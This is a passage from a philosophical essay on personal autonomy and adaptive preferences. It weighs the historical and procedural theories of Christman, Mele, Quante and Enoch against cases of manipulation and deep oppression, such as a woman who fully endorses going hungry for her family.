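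This stops the regress, but much now depends on what "inhibits" reflection, as much in Dworkin's theory depended on procedural independence. Christman's later essay *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* offers a criterion, which excludes factors that guarantee that a person's self-appraisal will come out a particular way. His examples include torture, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. A criterion is better than a list, but this one excludes some influences it should allow and allows some it should exclude. A loving home may guarantee that a grown child will never repudiate her dislike of cruelty, and few people would call that a distortion. A school that made approval very likely, without quite guaranteeing it, would not be excluded. The example of education suggests that a better test is whether the person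 was ever in a position to raise the question, and the village school might well fail that test.

The 1991 conditions also have difficulty with values learned in childhood. If the tenant learned deference at six, the test is whether she would have objected then if she had attended to what was happening to her. She probably would not have, because her only standards for objecting were the ones the school was giving her. If we counted childhood itself as a factor that inhibits reflection, nobody's early values would pass.

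### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

Mele's main objection was that the conditions concern only the past. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) retells Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain effects directly. Her craving becomes irresistible. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and judges it best to get rid of the craving at once, but she can't. Alice did not resist the development of this desire, and she was thinking clearly when she brought it about. On the 1991 account she is therefore autonomous with respect to it and always will be, even though she now has it against her will.

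Mele concluded that we need to distinguish between forming a preference autonomously, continuing to have it autonomously, and being autonomous about its influence on what one does. He illustrates the last with a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and feels a fleeting desire not to run. Spectators have played pranks on her before, so she has a policy of ignoring such shouts, and she runs. The fleeting desire does not reduce her autonomy. Mele says her autonomy might be reduced if she judged it best not to run but could not control her desire to run. That desire might have the same history in both cases.

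Mele proposed a further condition for continuing to have a desire autonomously: the person either can shed the desire or does not rationally judge it best to do so. Alice fails this condition, but a devoted father who could not stop caring about his children meets it, provided he has no reason to want to stop. Mele also noticed that Christman's rationality requirement applied only to reflection on how the desire developed. Someone might acquire a desire sensibly and then lose the ability to think sensibly about it. According to Mele, Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well.

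In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) widened the account to cover character traits and many other psychological states. He also suggested that a person's power to act effectively on her desires is closer to what philosophers call positive freedom than to autonomy. That is a fair reply about the sprinter, because a critic of domination wants to know whether the tenant's deference is her own, not whether a runner can control her legs at the starting line. It is a weaker reply about Alice, who no longer endorses her desire in any sense.

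Christman also named two problems he had not solved. First, what someone would have done in a hypothetical situation can depend on irrelevant accidents. Second, people may judge a trait differently from how they judge the way they acquired it. He wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques of his "crotchety old teacher". This is a serious problem for the 1991 conditions, which imply that a pupil who would have resisted those lessons lacks autonomy in her love of playing.

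### Ann, Beth and bypassing

Mele set out a rival theory in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Its best-known case concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely long hours, loves it, and came to this way of life on her own. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful reflection, that other things in life matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he has psychologists identify the values that make Ann so productive, and brainwashers secretly install those values in Beth and remove any that compete with them. Beth wakes up a contented workaholic. If she examines her new life, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers.

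Weimer calls such pairs "psychological twins". Most people are inclined to say that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, but a present-state theory like Frankfurt's has to treat them alike. Christman's 1991 conditions easily distinguish them, because the old Beth would have resisted the change as strongly as she could.

Mele explains the difference by the route that the new values took. When the dean argued with Beth, his arguments had to get past her judgement, and they failed. The brainwashers went around her judgement. Mele calls this bypassing, and builds it into a technical notion that he writes as "compulsion*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from ordinary compulsion. In Weimer's account of the theory, people are compelled* to have a preference if:

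1. they acquired it by a route that bypassed their capacities for controlling their own mental lives;
2. the bypassing has left them practically unable to shed it;
3. they did not arrange the bypassing themselves;
4. they have never had other preferences that would support identifying with it, leaving aside any that earlier bypassing had fixed in them against their will.

The relevant capacities include rationally assessing and revising one's values, and identifying with values on the basis of informed reflection. Someone is practically unable to shed a value if their own psychology keeps them from creating the conditions in which they could shed it, and those conditions won't arise by themselves. Beth is in this position because she now judges everything else in her life by the values the brainwashers installed. She did not ask for the treatment, and nothing in her old outlook supported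 the result. If she had always wished she cared more about her work, the last condition would not hold, and Mele would not count her as compelled*. The smoker who hires a hypnotist isn't compelled* either, since she arranged the bypassing.

This is an advance on Dworkin, who gave no principle for his list of influences that subvert reflection. Mele's principle does not depend on whether the preference is good or whether the influence was wrong. The dean's brainwashing would bypass Beth's judgement even if her new life were better.

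Weimer found a gap in Mele's later theory, however. Alice used her own capacities to become an addict, so nothing bypassed them, and she is not compelled*. The theory therefore cannot support the point Mele had used her to make. Weimer would add a condition about how people maintain their preferences, and argues that being able to carry out a decision to change is not enough. He imagines another addict who has the willpower to quit if she ever judged it best, but who is as stuck as Alice because her addiction stops her from thinking about whether to quit. Similarly, Martin Luther's inability to give up his convictions need not count against his autonomy, but we might begin to doubt his autonomy if someone had shown him reliable evidence that the passages he relied on were forgeries and he could not take it in.

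Weimer's condition is that people can recognise when new evidence warrants a review, carry out the review rationally, and act on the result. He borrows part of it from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who let people decide for themselves how much contrary evidence should make them reconsider. Weimer drops that feature and treats whether the evidence warrants a review as a matter of fact. The addict who thinks she has everything under control therefore fails his condition, but somebody else may have to decide whether her evidence warrants a review.

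Mele has since applied the same method to moral responsibility. Wenzel, in *Manipulated Agents*, a review of Mele's 2019 book of that name, describes the case of Sally and Chuck. Sally has always been good and Chuck has always been bad, until manipulators turn Sally overnight into something like Chuck's twin. Both do the same terrible thing the next day, and Mele holds only Chuck responsible. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, explains why he rules out a bad history but doesn't require a good one. He imagines Athena, who is magically created as an adult, with beliefs and values she can shed. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees no reason to deny that her values are her own, even though she has no past.

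Sally and Beth are persuasive examples largely because each had a settled character that the manipulators destroyed. In the 2025 paper, Mele describes a victim who was responsible for having values that had for years ruled out even wanting to do the act in question. The manipulators then changed the victim suddenly and radically. Mele offers this as only one way to lose responsibility, so it does not follow that everyone else is responsible. But the upbringing that Mill described has none of these features, since the Victorian girls had no earlier values for their parents to erase and the process was gradual.

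The idea of bypassing does not obviously help. A four-year-old has very little capacity to control her own mental life, so there is not much to bypass. If early training still counts as bypassing, then teaching her to be kind bypasses as much as teaching her to obey, and she may be equally unable to shed either value as an adult. If early training does not count, the obedient daughter's values pass the test. Bypassing is easier to identify once a child can ask questions. A teacher who answers a ten-year-old's question about why women obey has engaged her judgement, even if the answer is bad, while a teacher who punishes her for asking has bypassed it.

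Bypassing can also happen without a manipulator. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* considers variants in which something other than an agent produces the same change. If a brain injury had turned Beth into a second Ann, her new values would be no more her own than the ones the dean paid for. Gabriel De Marco describes the main rivals to bypassing theories as those that focus on the manipulator, and natural accidents are the standard difficulty for these rivals because no manipulator is involved. Bypassing seems the better theory of autonomy, but a critic of domination would still have to show, as with adaptive preferences, whose power produced the change.

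### From resistance to alienation

Christman came to agree that asking people to accept the process had been a mistake. He now asks what they would think of the trait itself if they knew how they came by it. Someone might consider his upbringing too restrictive but accept the person it produced. But a woman might be devoted to a revolutionary movement only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it is not autonomous.

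The full version appears in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes at length. It applies to the values and commitments around which people organise their lives. A person is autonomous with respect to such a value if:

1. she is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of it, which takes social, bodily and emotional abilities as well as intellectual ones;
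2. she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
3. if she reflected on it in a sustained way, under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of its history,
4. she would not be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life;
5. no distorting factor constrains this imagined reflection.

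The first two conditions concern competence and the rest concern authenticity. Christman presents the set as sufficient for autonomy. He describes alienation as a strong reaction in which someone feels constrained by a trait and decidedly wants to repudiate it. He says a person alienated from a trait they cannot get rid of is not autonomous with respect to it.

These changes deal with several of the earlier problems. The pianist can pass the test even if she hates her teacher, as long as she loves the piano. Alice fails because she repudiates her craving but cannot get rid of it, while Luther and the devoted father pass because they do not want to change. The tenant who learned deference at six can now be judged by what she would think of it today rather than by what she would have done at six. Christman's test also improves on Dworkin's 1988 theory, which required a capacity for reflection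 but not its use. Under Christman's test, a tenant who has never reflected on landlords, though she could, fails if she would repudiate her deference after thinking about it.

Christman stopped requiring people to identify with their values because he thought "identify" could mean two things, one too weak for autonomy and the other too strong. It can mean merely acknowledging that a trait is part of oneself, but an addict may admit to his addiction and still loathe it. It can also mean wholehearted endorsement, but most people have mixed feelings about much of who they are, and Christman thinks an ironic acceptance of this may even be healthy. If autonomy required people to be wholehearted, many ordinary choices would not count as autonomous, and others might feel entitled to override them. Non-alienation requires more than acknowledgement but less than wholehearted endorsement. A woman with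 doubts about her religion can be autonomous in practising it, as long as she would not want to give it up.

Beth's case brings out a problem with the revision. The 1991 conditions depend on whether the old Beth would have resisted, while the 2009 conditions depend on how the new Beth would respond to her history. Weimer objects that her response will depend on her present state of mind, which the brainwashers designed, so the test may again fail to separate her from Ann. This objection is not quite right as it stands, because the two women would be reflecting on different histories, and Beth might be horrified to learn about the dean. But she might also be grateful to him, and a thorough brainwasher would make sure that she was. Christman can reply that the brainwashing distorts her reflection, but then only the ban on distorting factors distinguishes her from Ann, and her lack of alienation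 is irrelevant.

### Finding out what someone would repudiate

Even a well-chosen hypothetical question may have no answer that anyone can find. The tenant might respond differently if she were told about the school the day after the landlord forgave her a month's rent than if she were told the day after he evicted her neighbour. Christman's phrase about a variety of conditions is meant to even out such accidents, and it probably helps, but it doesn't specify which conditions to include or what to conclude if she would repudiate her deference in half of them. Reflection can also change what it is supposed to examine. Christman gives the example of a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to stay, the relationship may never be the same.

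Quante asks whose standards apply in the imagined reflection. If the tenant's own standards apply, and the school formed them, she will feel no alienation where an observer might think she should. If we instead rely on general assumptions about what people need and normally want, the test no longer depends on who she is. It would also bring back something very like the interests in health and shelter that Lukes attributed to people regardless of their preferences.

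A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related complaint. On Christman's account, people who have never examined their lives can be fully autonomous, provided that they would not have been alienated if they had. Someone else has to work out whether that is so, which is in tension with his insistence that people should speak for themselves. The reviewer would require at least some actual reflection. That would be easier to check, but it would count against the wrong people. If the landlord's school had kept its pupils from ever reflecting on landlords, the pupils would lose their claim to a hearing.

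Christman treats alienation as partly a feeling, and people can fail to have it for reasons unrelated to autonomy, just as they can lack the aversions Frankfurt looked for. The distorting factors Christman lists would cover some of these cases, but it is harder to see how they would cover pride. A woman who has obeyed her husband for forty years may be unable to repudiate her obedience because she would then have to regard those years as wasted. Her reflection could be sober, well informed and consistent, and she might still be unable to bear telling a story of her life in which obedience had no place.

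Quante adds that Christman sets the threshold very low. Christman sometimes speaks of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation, and he describes a deeply alienated person as unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. Few people are in that condition. If only deep alienation counts, the tenant who half suspects that her deference suits the landlord easily passes the test. If milder alienation counts too, the test becomes nearly as demanding as the requirement of wholeheartedness it replaced. Quante thinks Christman never says where between these the line should fall.

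Alienation from a trait also does not prove that something is wrong with the trait. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. Reflecting as his Christian upbringing taught him to, he tells himself that his feelings are only friendly concern. Christman uses Jude as an example of how reflection can alienate people from what they most truly want. Quante concludes more generally that judging one of your own traits to be bad is itself an exercise of autonomy, and is incompatible with autonomy only if the effects wreck your ability to act. He also regrets that Christman turns alienation into a matter of individual psychology. In Marx the word also describes social arrangements, and a critic could use that wider sense to assess a society in which people find it hard to develop the capacity for self-criticism. Lukes needed a concept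 like this. However, the critic would then have to say what is wrong with the arrangements, as well as what their victims would feel.

Finally, people don't know much about their own past. Hardly anyone remembers learning to defer, and Christman accepts considerable psychological evidence that people misidentify even their present motives. His test is hypothetical, so the tenant need not actually know her history. But we have to imagine someone describing it to her, and her response can depend on the description. She could accept her deference if told "the estate paid for your schooling" and repudiate it if told "the landlord paid a teacher to make you docile", though both might be accurate. Christman requires an adequate description without saying what makes one adequate.

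His main reply is that autonomy does not require knowing oneself well. He distinguishes between authority based on knowing the facts and authority based on being the person entitled to speak. Citizens may often be wrong about what moves them, and even about what is in their interest, but each is still entitled to speak for themselves, since political principles are legitimate only if the people living under them can endorse them. When citizens defend a view in public, they take responsibility for it and so make it their own, whatever first led them to hold it.

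This is a convincing reason to give the tenant a vote, but a much weaker reason to think that her deference is her own in the sense that Lukes's problem requires. If she defends the landlord at a village meeting, she has made a public commitment that her neighbours should treat as hers, but she may still have made it because of the landlord's school.

### Presuming autonomy until someone challenges it

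Quante thinks that these difficulties come from trying to state what autonomy requires in every case. He proposes instead that we presume people are autonomous and let others challenge this in particular cases, if they have good enough reasons. He calls this a default-and-challenge model. It works somewhat like the presumption of innocence, under which a defendant does not have to prove anything until the prosecution has made a case.

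The default depends on a capacity to evaluate oneself critically, which Quante believes human beings normally have. Whether someone uses it to approve of a trait, condemn it or reach no verdict doesn't affect whether they are autonomous. Philosophers and empirical scientists must then identify circumstances in which people cannot exercise the capacity or never develop it, and he mentions upbringing and education as possible sources. He doesn't expect the list ever to be complete, and we can never be certain that we have thought of every possible challenge, but he denies that this gives us a reason to doubt everybody's autonomy. He says the practice of treating one another as autonomous ultimately rests on trust.

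The proposal avoids the excessive demands that worried Christman. Quante's model doesn't require people to reconstruct the history of all their preferences, which nobody could do. The proposal also resembles Mele's view, which requires only that a preference lack a bad history. The tenant does not need a good account of how she came to respect landlords, and a critic who thinks she is dominated must point to something more specific than the fact that her views are convenient for the landlord.

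A rule about who has to prove something still needs an account of what would prove it, and Quante only sketches what counts as a sufficient reason. Christman's and Mele's conditions can fill some of this gap if we treat them as grounds for a challenge rather than requirements everybody must meet. A critic might find letters in which the landlord told the teacher to punish questions about rents, which would be evidence of bypassing. Or the critic might find that former pupils who moved away and learned about the letters came to reject what the school had taught them. That would be some evidence of what the tenant would repudiate, although people who leave may differ from those who stay. Neither finding depends on whether deference to landlords is good for tenants.

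The presumption of autonomy does little to protect people from power that leaves no evidence. If the landlord kept no letters and no pupil ever left, the critic has no grounds for a challenge, and the tenant counts as autonomous. Bachrach and Baratz faced the same difficulty with a consensus that nobody disputes. The alternative is to presume that contented people in suspicious circumstances are not autonomous until they prove otherwise, but anyone would find that very hard to prove about their own childhood. Quante's default is better for deciding whether to respect somebody's choice. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to investigate the landlord, since an investigation overrides nobody's choice and may be the only way to find the evidence that a challenge needs.

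## Whether endorsement is enough under oppression

The tenant who learned deference at the landlord's school might turn against it if she saw his letters to the teacher, but some people would not. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a young woman in a highly conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, where women often go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She chooses to do the same. He asks us to assume that she identifies with this preference completely. She wants to have it, she wants it to move her, and she has no higher-order desire that conflicts with it.

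Enoch calls examples like this deep oppression cases, in which a person fully endorses a preference that an oppressive setting gave them. The example has a factual basis in reports by the philosopher Serene Khader, but real cases are hard to identify. If the woman prefers going hungry to eating well while her neighbours shun her, she is only choosing the least bad option. Uma Narayan describes such choices as bargaining with patriarchy, as when Muslim women accept the veil as part of a bundle because they want some of what comes with it and have no power to choose its parts separately. A woman who is bargaining would eat properly if she could do so without a penalty, whereas the woman in the deep oppression case would go hungry even if nobody minded her eating. Enoch admits that outsiders will often find it very hard to tell the two women apart.

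### How she passes the procedural tests

On Frankfurt's account, the woman's desire to go hungry is her own because she endorses it without reservation. Christman's test looks harder to pass, since it also depends on what she would think of her preference if she knew how she had acquired it. Natalie Stoljar argues in Veltman and Piper's collection *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014) that women like her would pass it anyway. Young women who take up traditional roles would no doubt think it proper that their mothers taught them to. Paul Benson made a similar point in 1991, arguing that when a person has absorbed oppressive norms deeply enough, it isn't plausible that she would have rejected her training if she had noticed its effect on her.

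Stoljar adds that Christman's test may even favour resignation. Suppose a girl wants an education that her family will never allow, and after some miserable years the wish fades. Stoljar thinks Christman would have to say that the girl was alienated from her old wish and that the domestic life she has settled for is autonomous. This is a little unfair to Christman, because being frustrated by a wish is different from wanting to be rid of it. But Stoljar is right that the girl's life would count as autonomous under the test, because once she is content, nothing in her attitudes counts against it.

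Christman could reply that something has distorted the woman's reflection. His distorting factors include a lack of basic education and of exposure to alternatives, and many women in such societies lack both. But education does not always change people's minds. The woman might read newspapers, know that women in the capital eat as much as their husbands, and think them selfish. Stoljar concludes that procedural theorists cannot fully explain what is wrong with such a preference unless they bring in a moral theory.

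Replacing the test of reflection with one based on what people care about would not help. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that no procedure of rational reflection makes anyone autonomous, and that autonomous actions come from a person's substantive commitments through the motive of care. But the woman's hunger also comes from such commitments, since she cares a great deal about her husband and sons.

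A procedural theorist can also accept the result. Enoch imagines Frankfurt replying that if nothing in the woman objects to her hunger, she has no self for the hunger to violate. Her choice may be bad for her, or the product of injustice, but it is as autonomous as anybody else's. Enoch finds this depressing because it would mark "oppression's absolute victory", and he would accept it only if every alternative failed. Accepting it is less desperate than he suggests. Khader holds that preferences like this one are objectionable mainly because they conflict with the person's flourishing, and she denies that they are failures of autonomy. A critic who agrees with her can still condemn the woman's society, but can no longer claim that going hungry is not really the woman's own wish, and so must decide what is good for her before criticising her situation.

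### Adding values, self-regard or social conditions

Philosophers who think the woman lacks autonomy have mostly added conditions to the procedural ones. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes a similar woman, who was brought up to think that women should be subordinate and judges on reflection that her life is good. On one approach, she is autonomous only if she can revise her values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. If her values plainly damage her fulfilment, that is a sign that she can't revise them in this way.

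Stoljar defended a more specific requirement in 2000. She appealed to what she called the "feminist intuition". *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry, 2020) explains this as the intuition that choices motivated by oppressive socialization are not autonomous. The standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. When she has wishes of her own, she counts them as less important than his. She agrees that women are men's equals in mind and body, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud of doing it well. Stoljar holds that the wife is not autonomous because she acts on a false norm that ties a woman's worth to pleasing men.

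This would explain why endorsement does not help the starving woman. If she approves of going hungry because she believes good wives do, her approval depends on the same false norm as her preference. But the falsity of the norm is probably not what matters. Enoch considers someone who acts on a false moral belief picked up from a mistaken book. He is inclined to say, with some hesitation, that this person need not be any less autonomous. If that is right, the problem with the starving woman's belief is how she acquired it.

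Benson looked instead at how people regard themselves. In 1994 he connected free agency with a sense of one's own worth, and he later held that autonomous people treat themselves as having the authority to answer for what they do. They must be able to meet challenges that they think others might appropriately raise. Philosophers call this requirement weakly substantive because it does not name any goal that a person must have. It fits people whom abuse has left feeling that their opinions don't count, but it fits the starving woman less well. Khader finds it implausible that most people with such preferences see themselves as unworthy human beings who can make no claims on others. The woman may be proud of her sacrifice and ready to defend it. Benson's condition also depends on which challenges she thinks are appropriate, so if she thinks that only her elders may question a wife's conduct,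 she need only be able to answer them.

Andrea Westlund similarly asks whether deferential people hold themselves answerable for their commitments. This test would rule out a wife who, when asked why she defers, could only repeat her husband's view. But Hill's Deferential Wife has a reply to the feminists who challenge her, and the starving woman could have one too. Westlund believes that answerability protects her account against deep oppression cases because it is a social condition, external to the person's own attitudes. Enoch doubts this, and a test of willingness to engage with critics seems unable to exclude someone who engages with them and remains unmoved.

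Marina Oshana's conditions exclude the woman much more clearly, because several of them concern her circumstances and not her mind. In addition to rationality and self-respect, Oshana requires that:

1. the person is secure against others who could take away her power to run her own life;
2. she can pursue goals that differ from those of people with authority over her;
3. she does not have to take responsibility for other people's needs, unless her particular role makes this reasonable;
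4. she has enough money to stay independent;
5. nobody is deceiving her.

The starving woman probably fails most of Oshana's conditions, whatever she thinks about her life. They are also much easier to check than claims about hypothetical reflection, since a researcher can find out who controls the household's money. But they apply to a person's whole situation, so two women in the same household would fail them equally, even if one starved herself gladly and the other stole food at night.

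### Christman's defence of the procedural view

In his chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, Christman uses four women, based on real stories, to argue that circumstances cannot settle whether a person is autonomous. Abby was a keen runner until a car accident left her paralysed. After a period of despair, she lost interest in running and became an accomplished writer. Bernice had a similar accident but never adjusted. She drinks, has cut herself off from her friends and resents losing her old life. Kaew left Thailand for what she thought was factory work in Japan, but had to work off an enormous debt in a brothel. After she had paid off the debt, she stayed, became a manager and helped to traffic other women. Irina was forced into the same kind of work but never stopped hating it, and she hides money and makes elaborate plans to escape.

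Adapting seems to have restored Abby's autonomy and damaged Kaew's, while refusing to adapt seems to have damaged Bernice's and preserved Irina's. Christman rejects the obvious explanation, that Kaew and Irina are victims of injustice while nobody wronged Abby and Bernice, because Kaew and Irina suffered much the same injustice and still differ. He also cites Charity Bowery, an enslaved woman in North Carolina who was determined to buy her children's freedom while her owner sold them one after another. She met almost none of Oshana's conditions. Christman thinks she had a minimal autonomy that people lose when they take on their oppressors' values, though he does not call her fully autonomous.

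Christman's explanation is what he calls reflexive self-affirmation. People act as a certain kind of person, such as a teacher, a mother or a rebel, and when things go well, doing so reinforces their sense that being such a person is worthwhile. Irina rejects the identity of a prostitute even while working as one, and acts as a survivor. Bernice can't find a way of seeing herself that makes her present life seem worth pursuing. Christman agrees with Benson that autonomy requires a sense of self-worth, but for a different reason. He requires it because people can't govern themselves without it, and he does not claim that it is the correct way to value oneself.

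This accounts well for Irina and Bernice but does not help with deep oppression. Christman leaves Kaew's case open, and says we should call her autonomous if she meets the other conditions and sees herself as a resilient survivor who provides for her family. One of his examples of a self-affirming thought is a mother's thought that she puts her children's needs above her own. The starving woman thinks this every time she gives away her food, and each sacrifice confirms her sense that she is a good mother. Such self-affirmation could result from her oppression.

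Christman accepts such results. He had already argued in 2004 that oppression is compatible with autonomy, partly out of concern for the standing of the oppressed. Daventry reports him as holding that if a woman has accepted a subservient position out of sincere and reflective religious devotion, denying her autonomy is "tantamount to silencing" her. Marilyn Friedman similarly warns that a demanding account of autonomy will lead people to regard more of their fellow human beings as failures who do not deserve respect. She adds that traditional feminine lives often express values worth caring about. Diana Meyers objects that substantive accounts expect victims of injustice to do too much of the work of fighting it, because they would have to find ways around patriarchal institutions before they counted as autonomous.

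Daventry replies that disrespect is the wrong kind of evidence. Denying that a woman is autonomous would be disrespectful if she were, but that is the point in dispute. The argument works only if there is a group of people whose autonomy we could not respectfully deny even before we knew what autonomy was, and Daventry can't find one. Someone's belief that her conduct is good does not by itself make it disrespectful to call that conduct immoral. Most philosophers in this debate, including Friedman, also accept that people deserve basic respect because they are capable of autonomy, whether or not they achieve it. Daventry answers Meyers by pointing out that those who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as strong a duty to repair the damage as its victims do.

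Daventry is right that the argument from respect cannot show that the starving woman's preference is her own. The argument is better understood as a warning about how people use theories of autonomy. An aid worker who has learned that village women lack autonomy may stop asking them questions. Christman proposes that people should take part in deciding whether they are autonomous, partly because they often need to talk with someone to work out what they value. That is good advice for the aid worker, whichever theory of autonomy is true.

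### A history of injustice

Enoch agrees with Christman that people can autonomously prefer anything, and gives three arguments against judging autonomy by the content of a preference. First, suppose that somebody wants something bad and we use unjust means to make them want something better. There is nothing wrong with what they now want, but the preference is still not fully theirs. Second, we can imagine someone autonomously holding any preference, however harmful. A woman might starve herself for her husband out of pure love, in a society where nobody does this or expects it of women. Third, the original example is persuasive only because the woman grew up in a patriarchal society, so we have little reason to blame the content of her preference.

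In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous* (2024), Richard Pettigrew supports the second argument with a milder example, Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House. She takes the leg when there is chicken, sits in the draught and never has a wish of her own. If a man in a fairly equal society had formed the same preferences through reflection and a balanced upbringing, we might think him odd but almost admirable, and we wouldn't question his autonomy.

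These arguments work against anyone who thinks a preference is nonautonomous simply because it is bad for the person. They work less well against Stoljar, because she objects to the norm that motivates the Deferential Wife, and a woman who starved herself purely out of love would not be acting on that norm.

Enoch is equally critical of historical accounts that avoid moral terms. Some of them list influences that undermine autonomy, such as coercion and manipulation, but he doubts that anyone can define these without moral terms. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, for instance, seems to depend on what the other person was already entitled to. It is also unclear that anybody coerced or manipulated the starving woman, and a list does not explain what its items have in common. On other accounts, like Christman's, autonomy depends on what the person would think of her history. Deep oppression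 cases count against these accounts.

This criticism leaves out Mele's idea of bypassing, which is morally neutral and explains what brainwashing and hypnosis have in common. But bypassing could not distinguish teaching a small child to be kind from teaching her to obey.

Enoch's own proposal can distinguish the two kinds of teaching. He holds that a preference has an autonomy deficit if an injustice to the person helped to shape it in the relevant way. Parents can violate a small child's rights even if she cannot yet judge what they teach her. If we think that parents wrong a daughter by raising her to serve men but not by raising her to be kind, then only her obedience is suspect. This standard seemed unpromising as a reading of Dworkin because it requires the critic to show first that the person was wronged. Enoch accepts that consequence and sees no reason to expect a morally neutral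 answer to the question of whose preference it is.

Enoch values being the author of one's own life. He calls this non-alienation and distinguishes it from sovereignty, or having the last word. He returned to the distinction in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022). Christman uses "non-alienation" for an attitude people have towards their own traits, but in Enoch's sense a woman can lack it without feeling alienated from anything. When she acts on a preference caused by injustice, he says, her oppressors are shaping her life by shaping what she wants, and she is more like a pawn than an author. He admits that he has no analysis of authorship and is gambling that a good one would support him, so the argument rests largely on our reaction to the examples.

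A teenager loves music and philosophy and would most like to be a great composer. She learns that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy even to the musical career she cannot have. Enoch thinks adaptive preferences like hers are usually irrational in one respect, because the pain of wanting something unattainable is a reason to stop wanting it but not evidence that it is less worth having. Her preference is still her own because nobody wronged her, but it would not be if someone had lied to her about her talent. Similarly, the fox in Aesop's fable who gives up on the grapes has no autonomy deficit of this kind, but he would have one if Aesop had taken grapes the fox was entitled to.

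Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. When an injustice helps cause a preference, the preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the larger its role compared with other causes. The injustice must be to the person herself, and it counts even if other considerations justified it. If something else would have produced the same preference anyway, the preference may still be autonomous. His account is partial, because a preference can also be less autonomous for other reasons, such as a false belief or a conflict with the person's higher-order desires. He insists that none of this criticizes the starving woman, since the fault lies in her situation and the people responsible for it.

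Enoch assesses preferences, not whole persons, so he can accept much of what Christman says about the four women. On his view, Kaew's willingness to manage the brothel is less than fully autonomous because injustice produced it. Irina suffered a similar injustice, but it never made her prefer the life she was leading.

### Making a preference one's own

Enoch thinks that when injustice has shaped a person's preference, she can still make it her own by endorsing it later. He suggests that she may first have to understand what was wrong with the preference and where it came from, and then endorse it "with her eyes wide open". He agrees with Christman that requiring active endorsement of every preference would be too demanding, but he thinks it is reasonable to ask for more after an injustice.

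Enoch's suggestion gives endorsement back some of its importance. Christman and Enoch both want the person to consider her preference in the light of its history, but Christman asks only what she would think if she did. Under Enoch's suggestion, the starving woman must actually do this, and until she does, her preference has a deficit in autonomy.

He adds that the motives behind her endorsement must not themselves have an autonomy deficit. Suppose that at forty she learns how her community came to expect wives to go hungry, thinks it over and still gives her husband the larger share of the food. If she does this because she still believes that good wives go hungry, she has not made the preference her own, since that belief comes from the same injustice. If she does it because he is ill and she loves him, perhaps she has. This requirement need not lead to the regress that troubled Frankfurt,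 because Enoch requires only that injustice did not shape her love, not that she endorse it as well.

In the deepest cases, though, the woman may have no such motive, because injustice may have shaped what she admires, whom she trusts and how she loves. She could then study her own history carefully and defend her life well, and her defence would still count for nothing. This is a more serious version of Christman's worry about silencing. Hearing that the fault lies in her situation may not console a woman who wants others to take her reasons seriously. Enoch mentions that such endorsement might make her life as a whole more autonomous, even if it doesn't make the particular preference autonomous. That might soften the result, but he doesn't develop the idea.

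### How an injustice has to shape a preference

Much depends on the phrase "in the right way", which Enoch illustrates with a kidnapping. Someone is held for years in a room that contains little besides a piano. He comes to love playing, and he still loves it after his release. Without the crime he might never have touched a piano, but his love of playing seems as much his own as anyone's. Enoch explains that the way the preference is shaped has to be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances, but the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to the piano playing. He concedes that this is not fully clear, and relies on our ability to recognise an irregular causal chain when we see one.

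The explanation does not fit his other examples. When Aesop steals the grapes, the fox stops wanting them because he can't get them, and he would also have stopped if a storm had destroyed them. The injustice of the theft is incidental to the fox's change of mind, just as the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to the pianist's. If sensitivity to injustice is what matters, either both preferences have a deficit or neither does.

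Enoch's condition also seems to count against the wrong people. The Untouchables who followed Ambedkar into Buddhism wanted a religion of equality because caste had wronged them. Injustice shaped their preference, but it did so because they recognized it as injustice. Lukes treated such conversions as some of the best evidence of what people at the bottom of the caste system wanted. Read literally, Enoch's condition would imply that the converts' preference was deficient in autonomy.

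Pettigrew raises a similar objection. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man can't end police intimidation or street attacks on his own, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to value working with them, and he would now choose it even if he could defeat the homophobia alone. Oppression directly formed this preference, but Pettigrew is reluctant to call it nonautonomous. Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own, or that he learned from experience how good collective work can be. Both answers are plausible, but the second would mean that some preferences produced by injustice never had a deficit in autonomy, and Enoch would need to explain which ones.

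Pettigrew's other counterexample is weaker. He imagines a society where adults correct girls who are selfish or cruel but never criticise boys, because they think men are naturally wise. The girls grow up with much better values than the boys. Pettigrew sees no lack of autonomy in the women, although the society is sexist. But the injustice to the girls is the belief that they are inferior. Correcting a child for cruelty does not violate her rights, so Enoch can say that the part of their upbringing that gave them sound values did not wrong them.

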